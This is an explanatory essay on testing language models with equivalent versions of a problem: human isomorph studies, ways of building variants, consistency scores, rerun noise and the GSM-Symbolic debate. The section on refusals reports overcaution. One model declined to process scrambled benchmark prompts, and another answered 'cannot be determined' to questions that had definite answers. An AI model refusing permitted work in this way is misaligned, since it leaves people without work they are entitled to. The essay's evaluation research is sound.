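# Testing whether language models reason consistently across equivalent versions of a problem

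## Equivalent problems and what they test

Language models can solve many mathematical and logical problems, but researchers disagree about how they do it. A model might work out an answer from the facts of the problem, or it might reproduce patterns from similar text in its training data, and a correct answer alone does not show which. Giving the model the same problem in several forms can help distinguish the two. A model that works from the facts should give matching answers, while one that depends on familiar wording may not.

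A small problem can serve as the example throughout:

> Mara has three boxes with four pens in each. She gives away five pens. How many pens does she have left?

Three times four is twelve, and twelve minus five is seven. The pen problem is a *base problem*, the original from which researchers make altered versions, called *variants*. A base problem and its variants form a *family*. Here are five variants of the pen problem.

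| Change | Wording | Answer | Strictly isomorphic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names | Tomas has three crates with four lemons in each. He gives away five lemons. How many lemons does he have left? | 7 | Yes |
| New order | Mara gave away five pens. Before that, she had three boxes with four pens in each. How many pens does she have left? | 7 | Yes |
| New numbers | Mara has six boxes with seven pens in each. She gives away eight pens. How many pens does she have left? | 34 | No |
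| Equation | Solve for x: x + 5 = 3 × 4. | 7 | No |
| Added clause | Mara has three boxes with four pens in each. Two of the pens are red. She gives away five pens. How many pens does she have left? | 7 | No |

### What makes a variant isomorphic

An *isomorphic reformulation* is a restatement that maps one-to-one onto the original. Call the mapping f. It pairs each object in the base problem with exactly one object in the variant, and each relation with exactly one relation. It leaves the quantities alone, and a fact holds in the base problem exactly when its counterpart holds in the variant. It follows that if the steps s₁, s₂, …, sₙ solve the base problem, then f(s₁), f(s₂), …, f(sₙ) solve the variant. In the lemon version f sends Mara to Tomas, boxes to crates and pens to lemons, so "twelve pens at the start" becomes "twelve lemons at the start" and nothing else needs doing. In the reordered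 version f changes nothing at all, and only the order in which a reader meets the facts is different. (The words "before that" matter. Without them the swapped sentences would tell another story, in which Mara gives away five pens and then has twelve.)

The other variants fall short of this for different reasons. Changing the numbers preserves the plan of the solution but changes every calculation in it, along with the answer, though the experimenter can work out the new answer beforehand. The equation leaves out the story about Mara and her boxes, so the solver no longer has to recognize that giving away means subtraction. The red pens add a fact that isn't in the original, and the solver must decide to ignore it.

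Usage in the literature is looser. Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, reserve the word "isomorph" for variants with new numbers, which are not strictly isomorphic in the sense used here. They started from 85 algebra story problems. In one, a man rides out of town on a bus at 20 miles per hour, walks back at 3, and takes six hours in all. The equation version is x(1/20 + 1/3) = 6, which already includes the one insight needed to solve the story version, that the two legs of the trip are equally long. Their "isomorph" has speeds of 10 and 2 and a total of five hours. The same plan solves it, but 1/10 + 1/2 is an easier sum than 1/20 + 1/3, so a model that plans correctly might still make more errors on one version than on the other.

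Nath and colleagues tested five models on these problems and found that the models often got one form of a problem right and another wrong, although average accuracy differed only modestly between forms. In the condition that covered all four forms, the models had to answer without showing any working. This is a severe restriction, since most current models do better when they can write out intermediate steps.

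A still wider class of variants keeps the task but lets the route to the answer change. In *Same Task, Different Statement*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept a rewrite if it preserves the meaning, constraints and goal, calls for the same answer in the same format, and is produced without access to the answer. A rewrite may add subgoals or turn a planning problem into a checking problem. The equation version of the pen problem would probably pass, and so would many rewrites with no step-by-step correspondence to the original.

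### The logic of the test

A model's *trace*, also known as a chain of thought, is the step-by-step reasoning it writes before or with its answer. A *reasoning model* is a language model further trained to write a long trace before answering. A trace is *faithful* if it reflects what actually determined the answer, and faithfulness has its own tests. *Contamination* is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. It is a persistent concern with GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021 and that anyone can download.

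Suppose a solver has a stable procedure for problems like Mara's, which is to work out how many items there were and how many went, then subtract. The procedure does not depend on the word "pen", so it gives seven for the pens, the lemons and the reordered text, and 34 when the numbers change. If a model reliably answers seven for the pens and something else for the lemons, it is not simply carrying out this procedure on both. "Reliably" matters because a model can give different answers to the identical text on separate occasions. This *rerun variation* is the baseline that any difference between variants has to exceed.

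The converse inference fails. Consider some shortcuts that a model might have picked up in place of the procedure:

- Answer "seven" whenever a sharing problem contains the numbers three, four and five. This gets the lemons and the reordered version right and fails only when the numbers change.
- Multiply the first two numbers in the text and subtract the third. This survives new names and new numbers (6 × 7 − 8 is indeed 34). It fails on the reordered version, where it gives 5 × 3 − 4 = 11, and on the version with red pens, where it gives ten.
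- Add up every number in sight. This gives twelve for the pens, twelve for the lemons and twelve for the reordered text, so it is perfectly consistent and always wrong.

Each kind of variant therefore tests for only some shortcuts. If a model passes when only the names change, that rules out very little. Even passing every kind of variant does not prove that the model is reasoning, because it may have learned all the versions. Variants are easy to generate, and developers can generate the same ones for training that researchers generate for tests. Benchmarks such as GSM-Symbolic, which fills templates made from GSM8K problems with new names and numbers, make it harder to recall a particular answer, but a model can still learn the template.

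It helps to put this in terms of probabilities. How far a result should move anyone's opinion depends on the ratio

P(result | stable procedure) / P(result | recall or shortcut).

When a model answers the whole family correctly, the top of the ratio, the probability of that result given a genuine procedure, is close to one. The bottom, the probability without such a procedure, may also be close to one if the training text covered the family, in which case the result carries almost no information. When a model fails on a variant, how much the failure tells us depends on the top. If solvers with a genuine procedure never failed on a restated problem, the top would be zero, and one reliable failure would show that the model lacked such a procedure. Studies of people can help test whether it is zero, since everyone agrees that people can reason at least some of the time, and psychologists have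 been giving them isomorphic problems since the 1970s.

### People and isomorphic problems

The form of a problem can affect its difficulty. *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks* (Zhang and Norman, 1994) gives the example of 73 × 27, which is much easier than LXXIII × XXVII even though the two problems are the same. The best-studied case is the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which in its simplest form has three discs of different sizes and three pegs. The solver has to turn a starting arrangement into a target arrangement by moving one disc at a time from the top of a stack, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one.

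Between 1974 and 1977, the psychologists John Hayes and Herbert Simon published a series of papers, including *The Understanding Process* (1976), that disguised this puzzle as stories about monsters holding globes. Monsters and globes each come in small, medium and large, and the goal is for every monster to hold a globe of its own size. *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) gives the rules of two such stories. In "Monster Move", the monsters pass globes to one another, one at a time. A monster with two globes may pass on only the larger, and no globe may go to a monster that already holds a larger one. In "Monster Change", each monster keeps its globe and changes the globe's size, again one at a time. If two monsters hold globes of the same size, only the larger monster may change its globe. No monster may change its globe to the size of one that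 a larger monster holds.

Globes in the first story correspond to monsters in the second, and monsters in the first correspond to globe sizes in the second. For example, "the medium globe passes from the small monster to the large monster" becomes "the medium monster changes its globe from small to large". Every position and legal move in one story has a counterpart in the other, and the shortest solutions are the same length, so nothing in the puzzle's structure could make one version harder than the other.

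People nevertheless took about twice as long, on average, to solve Monster Change. In 1985, Kenneth Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon extended the comparison to a broader set of disguises and found that the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, which was the original discs and pegs. *Thinking With a Mouse* (Lewis and Spoor, 1993) cites averages from Hayes and Simon of under two minutes for the discs and about half an hour for Monster Change. Times vary a good deal between laboratories. Six people who solved Monster Change with pencil and paper for Lewis and Spoor averaged 42 minutes, compared with 14 for a similar group in the 1985 work.

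Kotovsky and Kushmerick trace the difference to working memory. To check a move in Monster Move, a solver compares the globes at their current sizes. In Monster Change, the solver has to imagine a globe at its new size and hold that image while making the comparison. This extra step adds much too little time per move to account for the 16 to 1 difference, but it prevents planning. Solvers went through a long exploratory phase in which they moved slowly and ended no nearer the goal than they had started. Once they knew the rules well enough to think two moves ahead, they finished in a minute or so with few errors, and this final run looked nearly the same in every version. In Kotovsky and Kushmerick's computer model, working memory holds about five items, and the harder rule of Monster Change takes up five before practice and one afterwards.

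Lewis and Spoor prefer another explanation, which is that people cannot easily picture what a move in Monster Change would do because they have a lifetime's experience of objects that move and almost none of objects that change size on command. In support, they report that 20 people who could click on the globes and watch them change took about half as long as the pencil-and-paper group. The pencil-and-paper group had only six people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Under either explanation, the solvers were reasoning in both versions, but the reasoning was much harder in one of them.

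People can benefit from practice on an equivalent problem without recognising the equivalence. In *Why Are Some Problems Easy?*, Gunzelmann and Blessing (2000) gave 37 people three versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, with 12 problems in each. The versions differed in difficulty even though all three used the same standardised computer display. Practice on one version generally made people faster on the next, yet only two of the 37 could accurately say what the puzzles had in common. The benefit can also be delayed. In *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000), people who had trained on a version that involved moving objects showed no benefit on their first attempt at a version that involved changing the objects' sizes. The benefit appeared only by the third attempt.

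A change in performance shows that no reasoning took place only if a reasoner's performance would have stayed the same. People reason, yet their performance changes between equivalent versions of a problem. Models show signs of something similar. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on 1,064 problems in mathematics, logic and programming, using the original wording and several rewrites. Accuracy on the original wording ranged from 43.7% to 63.6% across the models. When a problem counted as solved if the original or any rewrite led to a correct answer, the range rose to between 80.0% and 86.4%. This measure is generous because it allows several attempts, but extra attempts at the original wording raised accuracy much less. Many of the failures on the original wording were therefore on problems that the model could solve in another form.

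The comparison with humans has limits. The puzzle studies mainly measured time, while most studies of models measure correct answers. A person who finds Monster Change hard can spend another twenty minutes on it, and a reasoning model can perhaps write a longer trace, but a model that must reply with a bare answer can do neither, so extra difficulty is likely to show up as error. More important, some disguises don't make a problem measurably harder for people. James Greeno in 1974, and Robin Jeffries and colleagues in 1977, replaced the missionaries and cannibals in the old river-crossing puzzle with other creatures, such as elves and men, and neither the solution times nor the pattern of moves changed measurably. The monster stories slowed people down by changing what it takes to make and check a move. Swapping pens for lemons involves no such change, so the human results do little to excuse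 a model that reliably solves the pens version and misses the lemons version.

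## Building variants and scoring consistency

A model that solves the pens version of a problem but misses the lemons version may still reason consistently. The answer key for the lemons version could be wrong, or the model might also miss the pens version on a second attempt. Interpreting a difference between versions therefore requires knowing how researchers built the variants and what baseline they compared the difference with.

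### Templates with slots

One way to make variants is to turn the problem into a form with blanks, or slots:

> NAME has A CONTAINERS with B ITEMS in each. NAME gives away C ITEMS. How many ITEMS does NAME have left?

The answer is A × B − C. Each slot has a range of permitted values, and some conditions involve more than one slot. For example, C cannot exceed A × B, because a person can't give away more pens than they have. If the problem were about sharing the pens equally among friends, the number of pens would have to be divisible by the number of friends.

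In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made 100 templates of this kind from GSM8K problems and generated 50 versions of each. They kept the numbers close to the original range so that harder arithmetic would not be mistaken for worse reasoning. Programs checked that no original value remained in the template's text, that the original values satisfied the conditions, and that they led to the original answer. The researchers then read ten random versions of every template. After testing all their models, they also reread any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly, since a mistake in the answer key would cause every model's correct answers to be marked wrong.

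Reading the filled-in versions matters because a template can work for some values and fail for others. If "boxes" fills both the container slot and the item slot (a name collision), Mara has three boxes with four boxes in each, and it is unclear which boxes she gives away. Ambiguity can also depend on the numbers. If the second sentence were just "She gives away five," then with three boxes of four pens, "five" would have to mean pens because there are only three boxes, but with six boxes of seven pens it could mean either pens or boxes, so the answer could be 37 or 7.

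Sometimes the templates already exist. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *UGMathBench* from 5,062 problems in their university's homework system, which gives students different numbers to discourage cheating, and took three versions of each. Extracting templates automatically is riskier. *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings* (Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues, 2026) uses ReasonAgain, an existing set in which a program extracted from each problem computes the answers for new numbers. The paper estimates that the answer key is wrong for about 8% of the GSM8K variants and 17% of those from MATH, a set of competition problems. The causes include rounding mismatches and programs that no longer matched the original problem. A perfect solver would therefore look inconsistent, scoring about 92% and 83% on these variants. Zhou and colleagues report that filtering out the bad items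 changed the measured gaps only modestly, but a small gap in such data would be very weak evidence of inconsistency.

Templates also work for logical form. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 base questions with four reformulations each. One base question states that if it is raining then the ground is wet, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. One reformulation replaces the rule with its contrapositive, "if the ground is not wet, then it is not raining", and the answer is still yes. Another asks whether the ground is *not* wet, which reverses the answer. Negating a question does not change its answer if that answer is "cannot be determined", so Gu and Chen checked each negated variant against an explicit label. They read all the base questions before generating any variants and audited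 the question families afterwards, but they did not measure how often two readers agreed.

### Rewriting by a language model

Templates vary a problem only where someone has put a slot. A language model can reword the whole text, but it can also introduce more kinds of error. For example, it might omit a quantity that the solver needs by writing "Mara gives away some of her pens", or reveal the first step of the solution by writing "Mara has twelve pens, in three boxes of four".

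Zhang and colleagues, whose rules for acceptable rewrites forbid both, audited their rewrites in three stages. A program looked for missing numbers, changed units and inserted answers. GPT-4o, which was not among the models under test, then compared each rewrite with its original, and the rewriting model tried again where a rewrite failed. Finally, people checked a sample. On 240 validated rewrites, two annotators independently marked each one legal or illegal. They agreed on 95%, but raw agreement is a poor guide when nearly everything is legal, so Zhang and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa:

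κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.72 overall but only 0.34 for rewrites that strip away surface detail, even though the annotators agreed on 91% of those. Chance alone would produce about 87% agreement on them, which left little room for improvement. The overall figures imply that, if the two annotators were about equally strict, each marked roughly a tenth of the rewrites as illegal, although these rewrites had already passed the earlier checks.

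More checking by models does not necessarily fix this. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) rewrote 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. For variants that only rename variables, OpenAI's o3 model proposed the names and a program rejected any name already in use, so equivalence did not depend on a model's judgement. They also made variants that change the setting and the answer but keep the plan of the proof. Five runs of o3 judged each of these variants, which passed only after two unanimous verdicts in a row.

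Hao and colleagues calculate that a flawed variant has less than one chance in ten billion of being accepted, assuming that a single judge errs at most 4% of the time. The calculation multiplies the error rates of ten verdicts as if they were independent. But all ten come from the same model, which will probably miss a flaw again if it has missed it once, so the real risk could be much closer to 4%. Their manual audit is better evidence. They checked 10% of the accepted variants and found no substantive errors. If that sample was about 105 rewritten proofs, the true error rate is probably below 3%.

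*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied typos, extra spaces, paraphrases and other changes to eight existing benchmarks. A model judged 100 examples for each pairing of a benchmark with a type of change, and three people checked the changes most likely to destroy meaning, such as deleted or merged words. All the crucial information survived in 99.8% of the judged cases. Even an equivalent paraphrase can bias a test. Paraphrases written by GPT-4o barely lowered most models' accuracy and sometimes raised it, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may find model-written text easier because it is more standardised. If so, a study that relies on such paraphrases will underestimate how much human rewording affects accuracy.

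### Transformations that a program can reverse

A third approach uses fixed rules and needs no judge. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies 13 such rules to problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. One rule reverses the order of the words, another writes the text in a zigzag across a grid, and a third alternates the words of two problems. Where a rule needs explaining, the prompt includes an explanation and an instruction to recover the original text before solving the problem. Golikov and colleagues also wrote a program to undo each rule. If the program restores the original exactly, the transformation lost no information.

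Software can still damage the text. Mathematical formatting uses backslashes, and reversing the characters of a word can put a backslash directly before the letter b. Some software reads that pair as a backspace and silently deletes the preceding character. Golikov and colleagues prevented this by inserting a space after the backslash. They did the same in the untransformed problems so that both versions were treated alike.

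A reversible change keeps the original problem recoverable, but the new version may not be equally hard. Golikov and colleagues regard the difficulty as constant because a person with pen and paper could decode the text, but decoding takes time and that person could make mistakes. Solving the scrambled problem requires decoding it as well as completing every step of the original solution, so the variant is not strictly isomorphic, and a model may fail on the decoding alone. Scoring the decoded text separately from the final answer would show how often this happens.

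### Four scores and their blind spots

Let y(i, v) be 1 if a model answers version v of problem i correctly and 0 if it does not. There are N problems, version 0 is the base problem, and versions 1 to V are the variants. The accuracy on version v is

Acc(v) = (1/N) Σᵢ y(i, v).

The *mean accuracy gap* is the accuracy on the base problems minus the average accuracy on the variants:

Gap = Acc(0) − (1/V) Σᵥ Acc(v), with v running from 1 to V.

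This is the most common score, and it can hide a lot of inconsistency. If 20 answers change from right to wrong and another 20 change from wrong to right, the gap is zero. It also goes by confusing names. Zhou and colleagues report an "all-variants accuracy", which sounds like the share of problems that a model solves in every version, but they define it as the mean accuracy over the variants.

The *flip rate* counts changes problem by problem. For a single variant v it is

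Flip(v) = (1/N) × (number of problems whose answer to v does not match the answer to version 0).

Matching allows for known changes, such as yes becoming no when the question is negated. When the numbers change, a wrong answer has no obvious counterpart, so researchers usually compare whether the answers are correct. If b of N problems turn from right to wrong and c turn from wrong to right, the flip rate in correctness is (b + c)/N and the accuracy gap for that variant is (b − c)/N. Some studies count only b. Hao and colleagues divide b by the number of base problems the model solved, so that a weak model doesn't look robust just because it had few correct answers to lose.

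Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, point out that the flip rate also misses changes in a model's probabilities that don't change its answer. For example, rewording a question might lower the probability that a model gives to "yes" from 95% to 85%, which leaves the answer as yes. They recommend comparing the probabilities themselves where these are available.

*Family consistency* is much stricter. It is the share of families in which the model gets every version right:

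FC = (1/N) Σᵢ y(i, 0) × y(i, 1) × … × y(i, V).

One wrong answer makes the product zero for that family. Suppose a model answers each of five versions correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. Family consistency is then 0.95⁵ ≈ 77%, so nearly a quarter of families count as inconsistent even though no version is harder than the others. With ten versions, family consistency would be 60%. If the model instead failed every version of the same 5% of problems, family consistency would be 95% for any number of versions. The score therefore depends on both how often a model errs and how its errors are spread across families, and results from families of different sizes are not comparable.

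Errors in the answer key compound in the same way. ReasonAgain has about six variants for each GSM8K problem. If 8% of the labels were wrong at random, a perfect solver would be marked correct on all six variants in only 61% of families.

Xu and colleagues call the same quantity "effective accuracy" and subtract it from average accuracy to get a "reasoning gap". They treat a gap of zero as the mark of true reasoning, although a model that gets everything wrong also has a gap of zero. The best of their 23 models, OpenAI's o1-mini, had an average accuracy of about 68% and an effective accuracy of 56.3% over three versions. If its errors had been independent across versions, its effective accuracy would have been only 31%, so most of its errors recurred on the same problems.

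*Worst-case accuracy* has two meanings in the literature. It may be the accuracy on the hardest version,

Worst = the smallest of Acc(0), Acc(1), …, Acc(V),

and Romanou and colleagues use a close relative, the drop from the base score to the lowest score within a group of changes. Elsewhere it means taking the worst result separately for each problem. When each version has one run, that is just family consistency under another name. The two can differ widely. In the example with five versions at 95%, the hardest version still has an accuracy of about 95%, while the worst result per problem gives 77%. Accuracy on the hardest version shows which kind of change does most damage, but it does not reveal whether different versions trip the model on different problems.

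### Testing a difference for chance

Suppose a model attempts 100 problems in both their base form and one variant. Eight answers change from right to wrong and three from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by five points. McNemar's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the variant were no harder or easier than the original. It ignores the 89 problems with the same result on both versions and treats each of the other 11 as equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a fair coin toss. The chance of eight or more heads in 11 tosses is (165 + 55 + 11 + 1)/2,048, or 0.113. Doubling this to allow for an equally uneven split the other way gives p ≈ 0.23, so a five-point drop would not be unusual even if the wording had no effect on accuracy. With 11 changes, the split would have to be at least 10 to 1 for p to fall below the conventional 0.05. The same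 proportions in 1,000 problems, 80 changes against 30, would put p far below 0.001.

Like the accuracy gap, McNemar's test detects only a net change in accuracy, so it misses changes that cancel out. If 20 answers go from right to wrong and 20 go from wrong to right, p = 1. The test also assumes that the problems are independent. For some comparisons, Zhang and colleagues pool eight models' answers to the same problems. This treats eight attempts at one problem as eight different problems, which probably makes the p-values too small. A statistical model called a mixed model handles such grouping better because it can give each family its own difficulty.

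### Rerun variation

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. If a model solves an item on 80% of its attempts, the probability that one of two attempts is right and the other wrong is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. On items like this, we would expect a flip rate of 32% between the pens and the lemons even if the names made no difference. When any change of answer counts, two different wrong answers also disagree, and the rate can reach 36%.

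At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next word, most of this randomness disappears. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran three models ten times at temperature 0 on 150 tasks that required a correctly formed call to a software function. Only 0.7% to 2.7% of the tasks, depending on the model, changed result between runs. They then made four cosmetic changes to the prompts, such as collapsing spaces or adding neutral labels. These changes barely affected average accuracy, but they changed which tasks the models got right.

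Chen and colleagues report that rewording caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning. That ratio is misleading, because it compares the spread of whole-test scores across reruns with the spread of results on single tasks across wordings, and results on single tasks always vary far more. Their published accuracies, correlations and standard deviations allow a like-for-like comparison of how often two runs disagree on a task:

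| Model | Same wording, run twice | Two different wordings (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.3% | 3.5% |

On this measure, the wording clearly matters for the smallest model and for Gemini. For the 70B model, changing the wording produced no more disagreement than running the same prompt again.

Models that write long traces usually run at higher temperatures, where scores vary more between runs. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports scores for fixed models on 30 AIME problems under three random seeds. Each score was an average over 32 attempts per problem, yet the standard deviation across seeds was still 0.7 to 1.2 points. If the attempts are independent, the standard deviation with one attempt per problem would be about √32 (5.7) times as large, or four to seven points,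 so a five-point drop on a renamed AIME set could easily be noise.

Many studies nevertheless run each version once. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026), for example, tests 19 problems under several rewordings with one run for each, so it cannot separate the effect of wording from chance. Romanou and colleagues split the variance in correctness into a part due to item difficulty and a part due to wording, and they attribute up to half of it to wording for some models. They acknowledge that, with only one run per version, the wording part also includes variation between reruns, so they call it an upper bound. The bound can be very loose. In the extreme case where a model solved every item 80% of the time regardless of wording, the method would on average attribute nearly all the variance to wording.

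The remedy is to run every version several times and test whether answers differ more between versions than within them. Yang and colleagues do this with a permutation test on 100 medical cases. They collect ten answers to the original prompt and ten to the altered one, and measure how much the two sets differ. Then they randomly shuffle the 20 answers into two new groups 10,000 times, measuring the difference each time. If the wording had no effect, the difference between the two sets of answers should be typical of the differences between shuffled groups.

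If an edit changes a model's answers more often than rerunning the same prompt does, the text matters, but the effect may not come from the intended change. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer on 14.1%. Without that comparison, the 14.9% would look like sensitivity to gender. In the 100 medical cases, 14 of 24 comparisons exceeded rerun variation, but only five of 120 tests exceeded a paraphrase baseline. The paraphrases were meant to change about as many words as the edit under study, so one matched a one-word edit by replacing "somewhat" with "fairly". A claim that models are specifically sensitive to names or to the order of premises needs a paraphrase baseline as well as reruns.

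### The best and worst of several tries

Chance has more influence when a study keeps only the best or worst of several results. If a model solves an item 80% of the time regardless of wording, at least one of six attempts succeeds in 99.99% of cases, and all six succeed in only 26%. *MultiQ&A* (2025), which scores a model on both its best and worst answers across perturbed questions, notes that a guessing model's best-case success rate is its chance of getting at least one correct answer in several independent tries. With four options and five versions, that chance is 76%, while the chance of getting all five right is 0.1%.

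The fair comparison for the worst of six versions is the worst of six reruns of the base problem, and the same applies to the best of several. *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration* (2025) reports a worst-of-reruns score called worst@k, which takes the lowest score among k answers to the same prompt and averages these over prompts.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much of the gain they found from rewriting problems could be explained by extra attempts. GPT-4o-mini solved 43.7% of the original statements in one attempt, 50.3% in at least one of three attempts, and 54.8% in at least one of six. Six attempts spread over the original and five free paraphrases reached 60.3%, and the original plus the stored structured rewrites reached 76.0%. Extra attempts therefore add about 11 points, and free paraphrasing adds only five or six more. The structured rewrites add far more than either, though the control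 covers one model, and some problems may have had more than six versions in the structured set. Zhang and colleagues also report very small McNemar p-values for the best result over all rewrites and the original. These are weak evidence that rewriting helps, because a score that counts a problem as solved when any version is solved, including the original, can never fall below the score on the original alone.

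*LPDS* (2026) searches for difficult versions of a template and finds higher error rates on them than on random versions. If a search selects versions because the model has just failed on them, some will be versions of ordinary difficulty that the model failed by chance. Testing the selected versions again with fresh runs removes this bias from the measured error rate.

### Extraction errors, token limits and refusals

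A program has to find the answer in a model's output before scoring it, and errors at this step can be mistaken for failures of reasoning. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) gave five small models multiple-choice science questions in several wordings, and their scorer read only the first character of each reply. One wording asked for step-by-step reasoning, so replies began with words such as "Let" or "First" instead of a letter choice. Measured average accuracy fell from 80% to 14%. When they searched the same replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is", they recovered about 94% of the loss.

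Limits on output length have a similar effect if one version leads to longer traces than another. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, a base model scored 66% to 67% on a set of contest problems but 57.3% under a stricter cap of 3,072 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Zhou and colleagues allowed reasoning models only 2,048 tokens. Golikov and colleagues allowed 32,000 and counted any answer that reached the limit as wrong, which puts scrambled problems at a disadvantage because the model must use some of its tokens to decode them.

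Refusals can also look like failures of reasoning. In the same experiments, Claude Opus 4.6's average accuracy dropped by 52%, mostly because the model declined to process scrambled prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training causes it to misidentify such text as an attempt to bypass its rules. Gu and Chen found a milder form of refusal in GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting. On 250 questions involving words such as "all" and "some", it answered "cannot be determined" 119 times. All 119 answers were wrong, since the questions had definite answers, but they reflect excessive caution more than contradiction, and family consistency alone cannot distinguish the two.

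## New names and numbers in school word problems

If a model's GSM8K score comes partly from memorizing problems in its training data, changing the names and numbers should lower that score. Several groups have tested this prediction, and they disagree about the size and cause of the drop.

### The GSM-Symbolic experiment

In October 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of whom worked at Apple, used their GSM8K templates to test 25 models. Four were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview. The other 21 were open models, which anyone can download, with 2 to 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each prompt began with eight solved examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. All models except the two o1 models ran at temperature 0.

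With 50 versions of each of 100 problems, the researchers could assemble 50 tests, each containing one version of every problem. A model that followed the same procedure every time, without slips, would get the same score on all 50. But the gap between the best and worst score was more than 12 points for Google's Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Of the 25 models, 21 also scored higher on the 100 original problems than the middle of their 50 new scores, often by more than one standard deviation.

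The researchers then changed names and numbers, both separately and together. When they replaced only the names of people, places, foods and currencies, scores varied from test to test, but the original score was close to the middle of the range. Changing only the numbers lowered the average score and widened the spread, and changing both did so even more. Because new numbers require new calculations, a drop could mean that the model had memorised the original answer or that the new calculations were harder.

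Other versions changed the amount of reasoning required. One problem asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so the answer is 10 × 0.6 + 50 × 0.5 = $31. Without the change of rate, the answer is 60 × 0.6 = $36. Adding a third rate of $0.30 after 25 minutes makes the answer 6 + 7.5 + 10.5 = $24, and also adding a 25% discount on bills over $10 lowers that to $18. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the models.

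| Model | Original problems | One clause fewer | New names and numbers | One clause more | Two clauses more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 87.6 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 |
| Gemma2-27B | 92.0 | 90.2 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 92.5 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.4 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.9 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 93.6 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 |

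Training Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 problems with one added clause made it slightly better at new problems of that length but worse at problems with two added clauses. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current language models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

The table shows that the models behaved differently. New names and numbers lowered GPT-4o's score by a tenth of a point, and o1-preview did as well on the longest problems as on the shortest. The longer problems are a poor test of consistency, because even a solver with a sound procedure has more chances to make a mistake on them.

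### Is the drop more than chance?

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov challenged the statistics. Their main objection was that the original score came from only 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini got 88 of them right, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 93%. Its average on the altered problems, 82.1%, lies inside that interval. Using Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions, they found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the altered problems and one did significantly better.

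They found weak evidence of a general drop across models. They used one model from each of seven families, because models from the same family are not independent. The p-value for the drop was 0.047 with the largest model from each family and 0.078 with the smallest.

They also argue that the spread in scores across the 50 tests is about what chance would produce. If a model had an independent 82% chance of solving each question, its score on 100 questions would have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.82 × 0.18) ≈ 3.8 points. The reported standard deviation for Phi-3.5-mini is 3.4. The expected spread grows as accuracy falls towards 50%, so greater variation on harder problems is not in itself a sign of pattern matching.

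In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They compare an ideal solver to a pupil who can do every primary-school problem and no secondary-school problem. On a test with ten of each, this pupil scores exactly 50% every time, and calling each answer a coin toss would miss the point. On this view, the quantities that matter are

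P(renamed version correct | original correct) and P(renamed version correct | original wrong),

which should be 1 and 0 for a true reasoner. Gemma2-9B did not come close to this pattern.

I think they are right that the spread is a real inconsistency.

At temperature 0, identical text gives nearly identical answers, so most of the variation between tests must come from the changes in wording and numbers. But a solver that used a sound procedure and made occasional slips would produce the same variation if the text affected where it made them. Mirzadeh and colleagues say people's results on such simple problems would vary extremely little, but they give no measurements.

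The published scores also seem to contain copying errors. Gemma-7B got 50% of the original problems right and its instruction-trained version got 33%, yet both average exactly 25.6% on the altered problems, with the same standard deviation. Four other pairs of models also share an average and standard deviation. An error in Gemma-7B's figures would matter because its 24-point drop is the largest in the comparison and one of the three that Fisher's test identified.

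Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the experiment on 20 of the open models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. Gemma-7B scored 48.0% on the original problems and 47.7% on the variants. Llama3-8B scored 7.6 points lower on the variants, though it had appeared to gain 13.6 points in the earlier experiment.

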